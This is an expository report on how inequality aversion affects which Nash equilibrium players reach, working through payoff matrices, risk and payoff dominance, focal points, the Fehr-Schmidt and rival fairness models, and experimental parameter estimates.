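# Inequality aversion and equilibrium selection: how preferences for fairness change which Nash equilibrium players reach

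## Games with several stable outcomes

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Many such situations have several stable outcomes, which often divide the gains differently. For example, two firms that need a common technical standard might settle on one that suits both moderately well, or on one that brings a windfall to the firm that invented it. Equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which stable outcome people will reach. Inequality aversion, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to reduce payoff differences, can affect which one they reach because people who dislike unequal results may reject an outcome that selfish people would accept.

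To predict what people who dislike inequality will do, we include that dislike in the payoffs, find the stable outcomes again, choose among those that remain, and compare our choice with experimental results. These steps rely on a few concepts from game theory.

### Players, strategies and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the games considered here, the players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. A two-player game can be written as a table called a payoff matrix. López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss, in *Does Payoff Equity Facilitate Coordination?*, used the two games below in an experiment that paid one euro for every ten points. One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

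| Game A | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 75, 140 | 75, 75 |
| **R2** | 70, 70 | 110, 110 |

| Game B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 90, 100 | 0, 20 |
| **R2** | 20, 0 | 40, 40 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. In Game A, if Column plays C1, Row's best response is R1, which gives Row 75 instead of 70. If Column plays C2, Row's best response is R2, which gives Row 110 instead of 75. Column's best response is C1 if Row plays R1 (140 instead of 75) and C2 if Row plays R2 (110 instead of 70).

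A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Game A has one at (R1,C1), where the players get 75 and 140, and another at (R2,C2), where each gets 110. Game B has equilibria in the same two cells, but the players get 90 and 100 at (R1,C1) and 40 each at (R2,C2). Games like these, in which players need to match their choices and can do so in more than one way, are called coordination games.

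All four equilibria are strict, which means that any player who alone changes strategy ends up worse off. Some games have no strict equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would rather have shown the other face. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. A player randomises by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available strategy. A pure strategy is a single strategy played for certain.

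Games A and B each have a mixed equilibrium too. In Game A, Row plays R1 with probability 8/21 and Column plays C1 with probability 7/8. Each player's probabilities make the *other* player indifferent between strategies, since a player who preferred one strategy would have no reason to randomise. This indifference means a player loses nothing by switching to another strategy in the mixture, so a mixed equilibrium is never strict. In Game B, Row plays R1 with probability 1/3 and Column plays C1 with probability 4/11. Each player's expected payoff is about 33 points, less than at either strict equilibrium.

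### The selection problem

The usual argument for Nash equilibrium, set out in the survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), assumes that there is a correct theory of rational play and that all the players know it. If the theory recommended that a player use a strategy that was not a best response to its recommendations for the others, the player would ignore it. The recommendations must therefore form an equilibrium. But the argument also assumes that the theory recommends a definite strategy to each player, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium to recommend when a game has two. Suppose that in Game A Row plays R2, aiming for the equilibrium that pays Row 110, while Column plays C1, aiming for the one that pays Column 140. Each then gets 70, and their combined payoff is the lowest in the table.

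Game theorists have proposed many stricter versions of Nash equilibrium, for instance to rule out equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Van Damme observes that a strict equilibrium satisfies every version anyone has proposed, so none of them can narrow the choice when a game has several strict equilibria.

A small example in Nash's 1951 paper has two strict equilibria and a mixed one. The first strict equilibrium pays 1 to the first player and 2 to the second, and the other reverses these payoffs. The definition of equilibrium doesn't favour any of the three. Nash wrote that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" the first strict equilibrium, but he didn't explain why.

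### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) tried to fill the gap by selecting a single solution for every game from its mathematical structure alone. Two criteria from their procedure have become standard.

Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In Game B that is (R1,C1), since 90 and 100 both exceed 40. In Game A the criterion selects neither equilibrium, because Row prefers the equal one and Column prefers the unequal one.

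In a two-player game with two strategies per player and two strict equilibria, risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is how much that player would lose by being the only one to leave it.

| Equilibrium | Row's deviation loss | Column's deviation loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, (R1,C1) | 75 − 70 = 5 | 140 − 75 = 65 | 325 |
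| Game A, (R2,C2) | 110 − 75 = 35 | 110 − 70 = 40 | 1,400 |
| Game B, (R1,C1) | 90 − 20 = 70 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 5,600 |
| Game B, (R2,C2) | 40 − 0 = 40 | 40 − 0 = 40 | 1,600 |

Risk dominance therefore selects the equal equilibrium, (R2,C2), in Game A and the unequal but higher-payoff one, (R1,C1), in Game B. Row has little incentive to stay at (R1,C1) in Game A, since Row would lose only 5 points by deviating.

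The reason for multiplying the losses is clearer if one considers how confident each player must be in the other before playing for a given equilibrium. In Game A, R1 is the better choice for Row only if Row puts the chance of C1 above 7/8. C1 is the better choice for Column only if Column puts the chance of R1 above 8/21, or about 38%. Van Damme measures the riskiness of an equilibrium by adding these thresholds. If the sum is above one, the other equilibrium is risk dominant. Here the sum is about 1.26. For (R1,C1) in Game B, the thresholds are 4/11 and 1/3, which add up to about 0.70, so (R1,C1) is risk dominant. Algebra shows that comparing the sum with one always gives the same answer as comparing the two products.

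The rule also fits Nash's unexplained observation. In his example, the deviation losses are 5 and 6 at the equilibrium people tended toward, giving a product of 30, and 3 and 2 at the other, giving a product of 6.

The two criteria can conflict. In the standard stag hunt, two hunters each get 4 if both go after the stag and 2 if both play safe by hunting smaller game. If only one goes after the stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 3. Hunting the stag together is payoff dominant. But a hunter who deviates alone from that outcome loses only 1, while one who deviates alone when both play safe loses 2, so playing safe is risk dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, arguing that rational players can rely on one another to act in their common interest. Van Damme finds their arguments not fully convincing and cites the game theorist Robert Aumann's point that talking beforehand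 would not help the hunters. Each wants the other to go after the stag whatever he plans to do himself, so a promise to go after it carries no information. Harsanyi later changed his mind and in 1995 adopted risk dominance as the criterion.

No such conflict arises in Games A and B. In games with more players or strategies, risk dominance needs a more elaborate definition than a product of two losses, and the relation can then be circular, so that one equilibrium dominates a second, the second dominates a third, and the third dominates the first.

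### Focal points

Harsanyi and Selten wanted the solution to depend only on the payoffs and the rules. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued instead that people who need to coordinate look for a focal point, an equilibrium that they expect one another to choose because it stands out. It may stand out because of precedent, symmetry, a landmark on a map or the order of the alphabet, most of which a payoff matrix leaves out.

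In one puzzle that Schelling tried on an informal sample of people, two people who cannot communicate each write down a claim to part of $100. If the claims add up to no more than $100, both get what they asked for; otherwise neither gets anything. Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, including $99 and $1, yet 36 of the 40 respondents claimed $50.

Schelling was wary of the natural explanation, that players split the money evenly because it is fair. An even split is also the simplest one, and he thought it counts as fair here only because the players know nothing that would make it unfair. In another puzzle, the players had to divide a tax bill of $25, again without communicating, knowing that one of them earned $100 a year and the other $150. The division problem has the same logic as the $100 puzzle, but 12 of the 16 respondents chose shares of $10 and $15,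 in proportion to income. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, most people split the bill equally.

The samples are tiny, so the exact proportions deserve little weight, but they suggest that a focal point can work against a player's interest. In one game, two players each said heads or tails. If both said heads, one got $3 and the other $2, and if both said tails, the payments were reversed. A mismatch paid nothing. Of the 22 people who stood to get the $2 from heads, 15 still said heads because they expected the other player to say it.

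### Money and utility

So far the payoffs have been amounts of money. Strictly speaking, the payoffs in a game are utilities, numbers that represent what a player prefers, all things considered. If both players are selfish and indifferent to risk, the distinction does not matter, because each can treat money as utility. It matters a great deal when players care how the gains are shared, so this report distinguishes the money game, which has only material payoffs, from the utility game, which replaces each money payoff with the utility the player gets from the whole distribution.

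Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, uses a small bargaining problem to show what goes wrong when researchers confuse monetary payoffs with preferences. A proposer offers a responder either half of a sum or 10% of it. The responder can reject only the 10% offer, in which case neither gets anything. If both care only about their own money, the responder will accept 10% rather than nothing, and the proposer, foreseeing this, will offer 10%. In similar bargaining experiments, many proposers offered much more and many responders rejected small offers, which early readers took as a failure of game theory.

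Weibull objects that the experiments tested several assumptions at once, including that the responder prefers a little money to none. If the responder would rather both players get nothing than accept the 90/10 split, and the proposer knows this, the theory predicts the equal split. The bargaining problem has three possible results, which each player can rank in six ways (leaving out ties), so the same rules and sums of money are compatible with 36 different games. Weibull also warns that putting fairness into the payoffs may not be enough, because people also seem to care about how a result came about, including what else the proposer could have offered, and no formula based only on the final distribution can capture that.

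Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying all of Row's utilities by ten leaves Row's preferences unchanged. This doesn't affect payoff dominance, which compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. Nor does it affect risk dominance, because both of the products it compares grow tenfold. But it changes the gap between Row's utility and Column's. Measuring inequality therefore requires a scale common to both players, and money is the obvious candidate.

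### Three ways fairness can matter

Fairness can affect which equilibrium players reach by changing what they want. At (R1,C1) in Game A, Row is 65 points behind Column. Moving to R2 would cost Row 5 points and close the gap entirely, which even a mild dislike of being behind might justify. Row would then play R2 whatever Column did, and a Column who expected this would play C2. The unequal outcome would no longer be an equilibrium of the utility game, so only one equilibrium would remain. In Game B the same dislike has very little effect, because Row is only 10 points behind at (R1,C1), and switching to R2 while Column stayed at C1 would cost Row 70 points and open a new gap of 20. Exact predictions require a formula for utility, such as that of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which subtracts from a player's money a penalty for being behind and another for being ahead.

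Fairness may also decide the outcome when nobody minds inequality, because it changes what players expect of each other. An equal division may be focal in Schelling's sense, in which case Row plays R2 in Game A simply because Column will probably play C2. The equilibria themselves do not change. López-Pérez and colleagues propose that players select the equilibrium with the smallest gap in money payoffs, whether because they dislike inequality or because they expect others to choose the equal division. Most of their subjects followed this rule in Game A, but most did not in Game B. Choices in a single game will often fit either explanation.

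Finally, an analyst or the group itself can use fairness as a standard for ranking the equilibria. Leoneti and Prataviera (2020), in *Entropy-Norm space for geometric selection of strict Nash equilibria in n-person games*, note that Nash equilibrium has no ethical content, since a stable outcome may be bad for everybody. To find the equilibrium that would suit a group best, they consider both how equal and how large the players' utilities are. Equality alone would be a poor guide, since in Game B it favours 40 each over 90 and 100. Such a ranking is primarily advice, so a group that chooses another equilibrium does not refute it. But Leoneti and Prataviera also suggest using the ranking to test whether groups do weigh equality and utility together, which would make it a prediction that can fail.

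## Choosing a utility function and its parameters

To turn a money game into a utility game, an analyst needs a formula for the utility each player gets from a distribution of money, and values for the formula's parameters. Economists have proposed several formulas, which often give the same answer. Where they differ, the choice of formula can determine which equilibria exist, so the analyst has to choose a formula before choosing among equilibria.

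### The Fehr-Schmidt function

The most cited formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They wanted to explain why people often turn down unfair offers when they bargain in pairs, yet accept very unequal results in competitive markets. For two players, i and j, with money payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

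The first term is the player's own money. The second is a penalty for being behind, equal to the envy parameter α times the gap, and the third is a penalty for being ahead, equal to the guilt parameter β times the gap. Only one penalty can apply at a time. At (R1,C1) in Game A, where Row gets 75 and Column gets 140, a Row player with α = 0.5 has utility 75 − 0.5 × 65 = 42.5, and a Column player with β = 0.25 has utility 140 − 0.25 × 65 = 123.75.

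In a game with n players, each player compares their own payoff with everyone else's, one person at a time:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other players. Dividing by n − 1 turns them into averages, so the penalty doesn't grow just because the group is larger. A player who has 10 while everyone else has 20 loses 10α whether there are two other players or fifty. Without the division, the loss would be 20α in the first case and 500α in the second. The formula doesn't include gaps among the other players, which is why Fehr and Schmidt call this kind of inequality aversion self-centred.

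Fehr and Schmidt also require β to be at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α. The last restriction means that being ahead never bothers a player more than being behind by the same amount. They based it on an earlier study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and another person. The participants showed a strong aversion to being behind and a weaker one to being ahead.

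Requiring β to be at least 0 rules out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist but argued that they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the bargaining, market and public-goods games in their paper. That argument may not hold for coordination games like Game A.

An example in dollars explains the upper limit on β. If a player who is ahead gives the other player a dollar, the giver's money falls by 1 and the gap shrinks by 2, so the giver's utility changes by −1 + 2β. At β = 0.5 this is zero, and the player is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away. Destroying the dollar shrinks the gap by only 1, so utility changes by −1 + β. A player with a β of 1 would therefore be willing to destroy a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible.

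α has no upper limit. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the richer player at least (1 + α)/α dollars. For an α of 0.5 that is 3 dollars, for an α of 1 it is 2 dollars, and for an α of 4 it is only 1.25. Fehr and Schmidt thought that behaviour in bargaining experiments pointed to at least a few people with an α as high as 4.

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with someone who has no say. Because the penalties are proportional to the gap, the function predicts that a dictator with a β above 0.5 will give half and one with a β below 0.5 will give nothing. But in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. A penalty that rises more than proportionally with the dictator's lead would account for these gifts, but it would make the formula more complicated.

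### Three rival models

In Bolton and Ockenfels's (2000) model, players care about their share of the total as well as their own money. Utility rises with the player's own money and, for a given amount, is highest when the player has an equal share, 1/n of the total (Fehr and Charness, 2024, *Social Preferences*). With two players, the model works much like Fehr and Schmidt's, but in a larger group, players don't care how the others divide the rest.

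Giving everyone the same extra payment also changes players' shares but not the gaps between their payoffs. Payoffs of 10 and 30 have the same gap as payoffs of 110 and 130, but the poorer player's share is 25% in the first case and about 46% in the second. Anyone who uses the Bolton-Ockenfels model must therefore decide whether to count payments such as the fee subjects receive for turning up.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, argued that economists had exaggerated the desire to reduce differences. In their model, people want to raise the group's total payoff and, above all, to help whoever has least:

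U = (1 − λ) × own money + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

Here λ measures how much the player cares about the group, and δ measures how much of that concern goes to the group's poorest member. Both lie between 0 and 1. A player with these preferences never gives up money to make someone else poorer.

In all these models, utility depends only on final payoffs. In Rabin's (1993) theory of reciprocity, as Fehr and Schmidt describe it, people judge an action by the intention behind it, and they want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them. The theory can therefore account for Weibull's point that people care what else a proposer could have offered. But it is harder to apply because a player's utility depends on beliefs about what others mean to do. It also covers only two-player games that can be written as a payoff matrix.

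For two players, Charness and Rabin put most of these preferences into one formula. A player's utility is (1 − w) times their own money plus w times the other player's, where the weight w can depend on who has more.

| Preferences | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | zero | zero |
| Inequality-averse | negative (−α) | positive (β) |
| Concerned with the total and the worst-off | positive | positive, and usually larger |
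| Spiteful | negative | negative |

The model allows for reciprocity by lowering both weights by a fixed amount if the other player has misbehaved. This is cruder than Rabin's theory but much easier to use.

Sign conventions for α differ across this literature. Fehr and Schmidt's α is a penalty, so a positive α means a player dislikes being behind. Fehr and Charness use α for the weight itself, so the same player has a negative α in their review. The estimates below all follow Fehr and Schmidt's convention.

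### Where the models disagree

Suppose that a person will receive 60 in any case and must choose how much two other people get.

| Option | Chooser | Second person | Third person | Total | Chooser's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 100 | 20 | 180 | 33.3% |
| Y | 60 | 50 | 50 | 160 | 37.5% |
| Z | 60 | 140 | 45 | 245 | 24.5% |

A chooser with Fehr-Schmidt preferences loses 20α + 20β at X, 10β at Y and 40α + 7.5β at Z. Since β is no larger than α, Y is best. A Bolton-Ockenfels chooser prefers X, which gives the chooser exactly a third of the total, even though the third person gets only 20. A Charness-Rabin chooser picks Z unless δ is above about 0.94, because Z's total is 85 higher than Y's while its lowest payoff is only 5 lower. Rabin's theory makes no prediction for three people. But if the second person had just harmed the chooser on purpose, a wish to retaliate would favour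 Y, which gives that person the least.

The disagreement also affects equilibrium selection. In Game A, a sufficiently envious Row will give up 5 points to leave the unequal equilibrium, so that outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Leaving makes both players poorer, so a Charness-Rabin player would never do it, and the game keeps both of its strict equilibria.

The Fehr-Schmidt function is a good choice when players know one another's payoffs and might pay to bring a richer player down. Bolton and Ockenfels' model makes more sense if players know only their own payoff and the group's total, as might happen in a large group. Charness and Rabin's model is the natural starting point when people are dividing money and nobody has wronged anyone. Reciprocity matters most when players can respond to what others have done. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged its importance but left intentions out of their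 formula so they could analyse markets and groups.

### Equality, efficiency and the worst-off

Many of the experiments that inspired models of inequality aversion used the ultimatum game, a version of Weibull's bargaining problem in which the proposer can suggest any split and the responder can reject any offer. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) report in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* that responders reject offers below 20% of the sum with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. But as Charness and Rabin pointed out, the responder can reduce inequality by rejecting an offer only when that offer is stingy. A rejection could therefore come from a dislike of inequality or from a wish to retaliate.

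To separate these motives, Charness and Rabin ran 29 simple games with 467 participants. In one, subjects could either take 400 each or take 400 and give the other person 750. Fehr and Charness report that 69% chose the unequal option, but a selfish person might do the same because it costs the chooser nothing. When the unequal option gave the chooser only 375, half of the subjects still chose it, giving up 25 to give the other person another 350, even though this left them behind. No Fehr-Schmidt player who dislikes being behind would make that choice. In Charness and Rabin's model, a player makes it if λ(1 − δ) exceeds 1/14.

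Across the games, few subjects paid to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff. Subjects put a large weight on the other person's money when they were ahead and a weight near zero when they were behind. If the other person had mistreated them, the weight fell and sometimes became negative. Charness and Rabin did not claim to have disproved inequality aversion. Fehr and Schmidt had argued that only 40% of people need to be inequality-averse to explain their evidence, and that claim is arguably consistent with these results. Charness and Rabin also admitted that their simplest model, which leaves out reciprocity, cannot explain why responders reject unfair offers.

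Engelmann and Strobel (2004) ran distribution experiments with about 380 economics and business students. They tested equality against efficiency (the total payoff) and against maximin (making the worst-off person as well off as possible). According to Fehr and Charness, Engelmann and Strobel concluded that inequality aversion mattered only where it coincided with helping the worst-off, while the desire to raise the total was robust.

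However, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) found that people who don't study economics put substantially more weight on equality, relative to the total payoff, than economics students do. The earlier result from economics students is therefore a poor guide to the general population, though it is still relevant to predicting what such students will do.

A recent experiment was more favourable to inequality aversion. In a trust game, a trustor decides whether to go in with a trustee, who can then share the proceeds or keep them. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) doubled the trustor's initial allocation. This should make trustees who dislike being behind less willing to share, and the frequency of sharing did fall, from 44.1% to 20.3%. Trustors seem to have expected this, since they went in 14.1% of the time, down from 34.4%. Stringhi attributes the fall in sharing mainly to aversion to being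 behind. But a Charness-Rabin player would also be less generous towards someone richer, so the fall in sharing alone is consistent with both models.

### The 1999 parameters

In their 1999 paper, Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β that fitted the results of ultimatum experiments. A responder who accepts a share s below one half has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), while rejecting gives zero, so the responder will accept any share of at least α/(1 + 2α). This minimum is a third of the sum for someone with an α of 1 and four ninths for someone with an α of 4, and it stays below one half for even the most envious responder, who will therefore accept an equal split.

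Proposers have to weigh the gain from a smaller offer against the risk of rejection. A selfish proposer who knows the distribution below will offer a third of the sum, because 90% of responders accept it and the proposer earns an average of 0.9 × 2/3, or 60% of the sum. Offering a quarter would earn only 45% on average, since just 60% of responders would accept.

| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Share offered |
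|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | any positive share | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

Fehr and Schmidt then used the same distribution to predict behaviour in other games. In one, a proposer made a single offer to five responders, and one of those who accepted received the offered share. If at least one responder has an α of 0, that person will accept anything, and the others gain nothing by rejecting a low offer. The probability that a group of five contains such a person is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In the experiment, about 80% of responders were willing to accept 2% of the sum or less.

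Shaked's polemical pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005) objected that ultimatum data cannot determine these parameters. A responder's decisions give some information about α, and a proposer's give some about β. Unless the same people play both roles, the data don't show which values of α and β occur in the same person. The data also don't determine β exactly, because an offer of half shows only that β is at least 0.5.

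Fehr and Schmidt's choice of 0.6 as the β of their fairest proposers affects their prediction for the game with five responders, which also requires the proposer's β to be below 5/6. A β of 0.84 would have fit the ultimatum data equally well, but the predicted probability would have been 50% instead of 83%.

Binmore and Shaked (2009), who preferred to explain such behaviour by social norms, repeated the charge that the parameters were not identified. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the parameters in three later papers on contracts, which assumed that 60% of people were selfish and the rest had an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had never claimed to find a unique distribution. They had called their 1999 distribution "consistent with the large experimental evidence" and described the test as crude. They said all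 three contract papers used the same simplified version of the distribution because calculations with four types were very tedious.

The reply largely concedes the point about identification. But Shaked had some reason to complain, because a later survey by Fehr and Schmidt called the predictions "quantitatively accurate", which suggests more than a rough check. The 1999 distribution is one that could produce the behaviour seen in ultimatum games, and anyone who borrows it should check whether the prediction still holds under other parameter values that fit equally well.

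### What later estimates found

Researchers have since tried to measure the parameters. If the same person plays both roles in an ultimatum game, researchers can calculate α from the smallest share s that the person accepts, since α = s/(1 − 2s). Someone who insists on at least 30% has an α of 0.75. This is imprecise near an even split, because a responder who rejects 45% but accepts half could have any α above 4.5. To measure β, a researcher can offer a choice between an unequal split and various equal ones. Someone who is indifferent between keeping 20 while the other player gets nothing and an equal split of 14 each has a β of 0.3, because 20 − 20β = 14. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) used ultimatum and dictator games and found an average α of 1.18 and an average β of 0.47.

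Most later estimates of α are lower than the average of 0.85 in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642). Their mean β was 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396), close to Fehr and Schmidt's average of 0.315.

The estimates behind these means vary widely. Before weighting, the median estimate of α was only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates were zero or negative. α was larger than β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, and the two were essentially uncorrelated. This conflicts with Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β cannot exceed α, which some recent work, including *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), has dropped.

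Much of the variation depends on the kind of experiment. Fehr and Charness report results from a later version of the meta-analysis, with 297 estimates from 41 articles:

| Experiments | Mean α | Mean β |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.533 | 0.326 |
| Dictator games only | 0.266 | 0.387 |
| Strategic games only | 0.727 | 0.214 |

In strategic games, where each player's payoff depends on what others do, people seem to mind being behind much more than they do in non-strategic choices, and being ahead somewhat less. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that estimates of α (aversion to being behind) from these games partly reflect a desire to reciprocate. Players may also see one another as opponents.

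People may misjudge one another's preferences too. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, a 2025 study of how people learn others' values, participants who made the choices had an average β of about 0.26 and an average α of about 0.02, and β was larger than α for 68% of them. Participants who had to predict these choices began by expecting the opposite, an average α of about 0.20 and an average β slightly below zero. Players with such expectations will overestimate others' envy and underestimate their generosity, which matters when the best strategy depends on what others will do.

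Averages can also hide distinct groups. In one set of estimates by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), which Nunnari and Pozzi reproduce, about 12% of people had an α of 0.437. The other 88% had slightly negative values, meaning they were willing to help someone richer than themselves. The average was −0.042, which is close to the value of zero for a selfish person and describes the envious minority badly.

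In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) used a statistical method to determine how many groups to distinguish. In four data sets, they found an inequality-averse type, an altruistic type and a mainly selfish type, all stable over time. In a Danish sample of 3,691 people that Fehr and Charness describe, 37% were inequality-averse, 30% altruistic and 33% mainly selfish. The inequality-averse share was larger in two Swiss samples, at 51% and 46%.

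The mix of types also depends on who takes part. Fehr and Charness compared studies that used another test, in which subjects repeatedly choose between an equal split and an unequal one. In these studies, 7% to 12% of students were inequality-averse, compared with 23% to 68% of broader population samples. Nunnari and Pozzi, by contrast, found no significant difference between students and other adults in average α or β. However, most of the studies they reviewed used students, and two populations can have similar averages but very different mixes of types.

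### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to give everyone the average parameters. With the average β from Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 0.315, the model predicts that every dictator will keep everything, although the 40% of people with a β of 0.6 would give half. With the average α, 0.85, it predicts that every responder will reject an offer of 30%, although 60% of the people in the distribution would accept it. Fehr and colleagues found that their three types predicted new choices substantially better than a single representative person did, and just as well as a model that allowed every individual to differ. An analyst may therefore need only a few types.

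Choosing the wrong comparison group can be just as misleading. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that subjects compare themselves with everyone else in the experiment, which is reasonable for a small group of strangers in a laboratory. Outside the laboratory, the relevant group may be harder to identify. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that workers in firms without unions compare their pay only with that of others in the same firm, while teachers' unions look at pay in other school districts. The choice of group changes the calculated utility. If a worker and one colleague each earn 50 and an acquaintance at another firm earns 80, the worker's utility is 50 when only the colleague counts and 50 − 15α when both do.

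An equal division may also be the wrong standard when people have earned the money. In an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2007), which Fehr and Charness describe, subjects invested money at a randomly set rate of return and then divided their joint earnings with a partner. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of subjects thought an equal split was fair, 38.1% thought shares should follow the amounts invested, and 18.4% thought people should keep whatever their own investment had produced, including any part due to luck. When views of fairness differ like this, an analyst can replace the other player's payoff in the Fehr-Schmidt function with the amount that the player considers fair. Otherwise, someone who keeps the money because they think it is fair may look selfish.

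Parameters estimated in one kind of game may not suit another. An α estimated from rejected ultimatum offers probably includes some retaliation, while dictator games involve no strategy. Games A and B fall between the two. Each player's payoff depends on the other's choice, but they choose simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other's move. The average α of 0.727 from strategic games may therefore be too high for Games A and B, and the 0.266 from dictator games too low. Working out the equilibria with both values, and with a selfish player as well, is safer than relying on either average.

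## Finding the equilibria of the changed game

Once we have a utility function and values for its parameters, we replace each money payoff with the player's utility from that cell, find the best responses again, and list the strict equilibria. The new list may be shorter or longer than the one for the money game, and the players may earn more or less money.

### Losing an unequal equilibrium

Suppose both players in Game A have an envy parameter (α) of 0.5 and a guilt parameter (β) of 0.25. The utility game is then:

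| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 42.5, 123.75 | 75, 75 |
| **R2** | 70, 70 | 110, 110 |

Only one cell differs from the money game, because the players get equal amounts in the other three. Row's best response to C1 is now R2, which gives 70 instead of 42.5. R2 was already better against C2, so it is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever Column does. Column will therefore play C2. The mixed equilibrium has disappeared too, so the equal outcome (R2, C2) is the only equilibrium left and the players no longer risk a mismatch.

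This result holds for any α above 1/13, or about 0.077, because Row's utility at (R1,C1), which is 75 − 65α, then falls below 70. The average α values from dictator games (0.266) and strategic games (0.727) are both well above that. Column's β makes no difference, because 140 − 65β is more than 75 for any β below 1.

The threshold of 1/13 is the money Row loses by leaving (5) divided by the resulting reduction in the gap (65). The same ratio gives the threshold whenever a player who is behind can leave an equilibrium without getting ahead. In Game B, leaving (R1,C1) would put Row ahead, and Row would leave only if α were above 7 + 2β. The most envious people in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution have an α of 4, so Game B keeps both of its strict equilibria.

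Some unequal equilibria survive no matter how envious the players are. In another game that López-Pérez and colleagues used, one equilibrium pays 75 each and the other pays Row 70 and Column 40. If only Column leaves the unequal equilibrium, Column gets 15 and Row gets 50. The gap grows from 30 to 35, so envy gives Column another reason to stay.

Fehr and Schmidt describe a market in which inequality aversion has no effect. Several proposers each offer a responder a share of a sum, and the responder can accept only the highest offer. The losing proposers get nothing. Whatever the players' α and β, at least two proposers offer the whole sum in equilibrium, as selfish players would. A proposer can't prevent an unequal result by bidding low, because somebody else will win, so even a very envious proposer prefers to outbid the others. In experiments in four countries, play reached this equilibrium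 after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt expect a different result if the winning proposer can withdraw an offer after the responder accepts it, because one envious person could then make everyone equal by destroying the sum.

So far we have assumed that Column knows how envious Row is. In practice Column will probably have to guess, but López-Pérez and colleagues point out that the unequal equilibrium of Game A still disappears if enough people in Row's position are sufficiently envious. Suppose a share p of them have an α above 1/13 and therefore always play R2. Even if all the others played R1, a selfish Column would expect 140 − 70p from C1 and 75 + 35p from C2. C2 is better if p is above 13/21, or about 62%. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution p is 70%, so every Column plays C2, and the selfish Rows then play R2 as well.

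This conclusion depends on the mix of types. In the Danish sample in which 37% of people were inequality-averse, p might be no higher than 37%. That is too low to make a selfish Column switch from C1, and slightly too low even for a Column with a β of 0.6, who would switch at about 39%. Game A would then still have an equilibrium in which Column plays C1 and the less envious Rows play R1.

### When envy leaves both players with nothing

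Losing an equilibrium can also make both players poorer. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Suppose that if they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and that both get nothing if they go to different events. The money game has two strict equilibria, one at each event.

A player who gives in gets 1 while the other gets 5, an outcome worth 1 − 4α to the player who gives in. This is negative if α is above 1/4, so the player would rather insist on their own favourite and get nothing. If the other player gives in, insisting is worth 5 − 4β, which is always positive. Insisting is therefore dominant for any player with α above 1/4. When two such players meet, both insist and get nothing, although both would have earned something in either of the lost equilibria.

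How much envy lowers the players' payoffs depends on what they would have done without it. Selfish players who can't communicate may well end up in the mixed equilibrium, where each insists with probability 5/6. In that equilibrium they meet only 28% of the time and earn an average of 5/6 each. Selfish players who could take turns would average 3 each.

Envy can benefit a player if the other player isn't envious. If one player has an α above 1/4, the other is selfish, and both know this, the selfish player will give in because the envious one never will. The envious player then gets 5.

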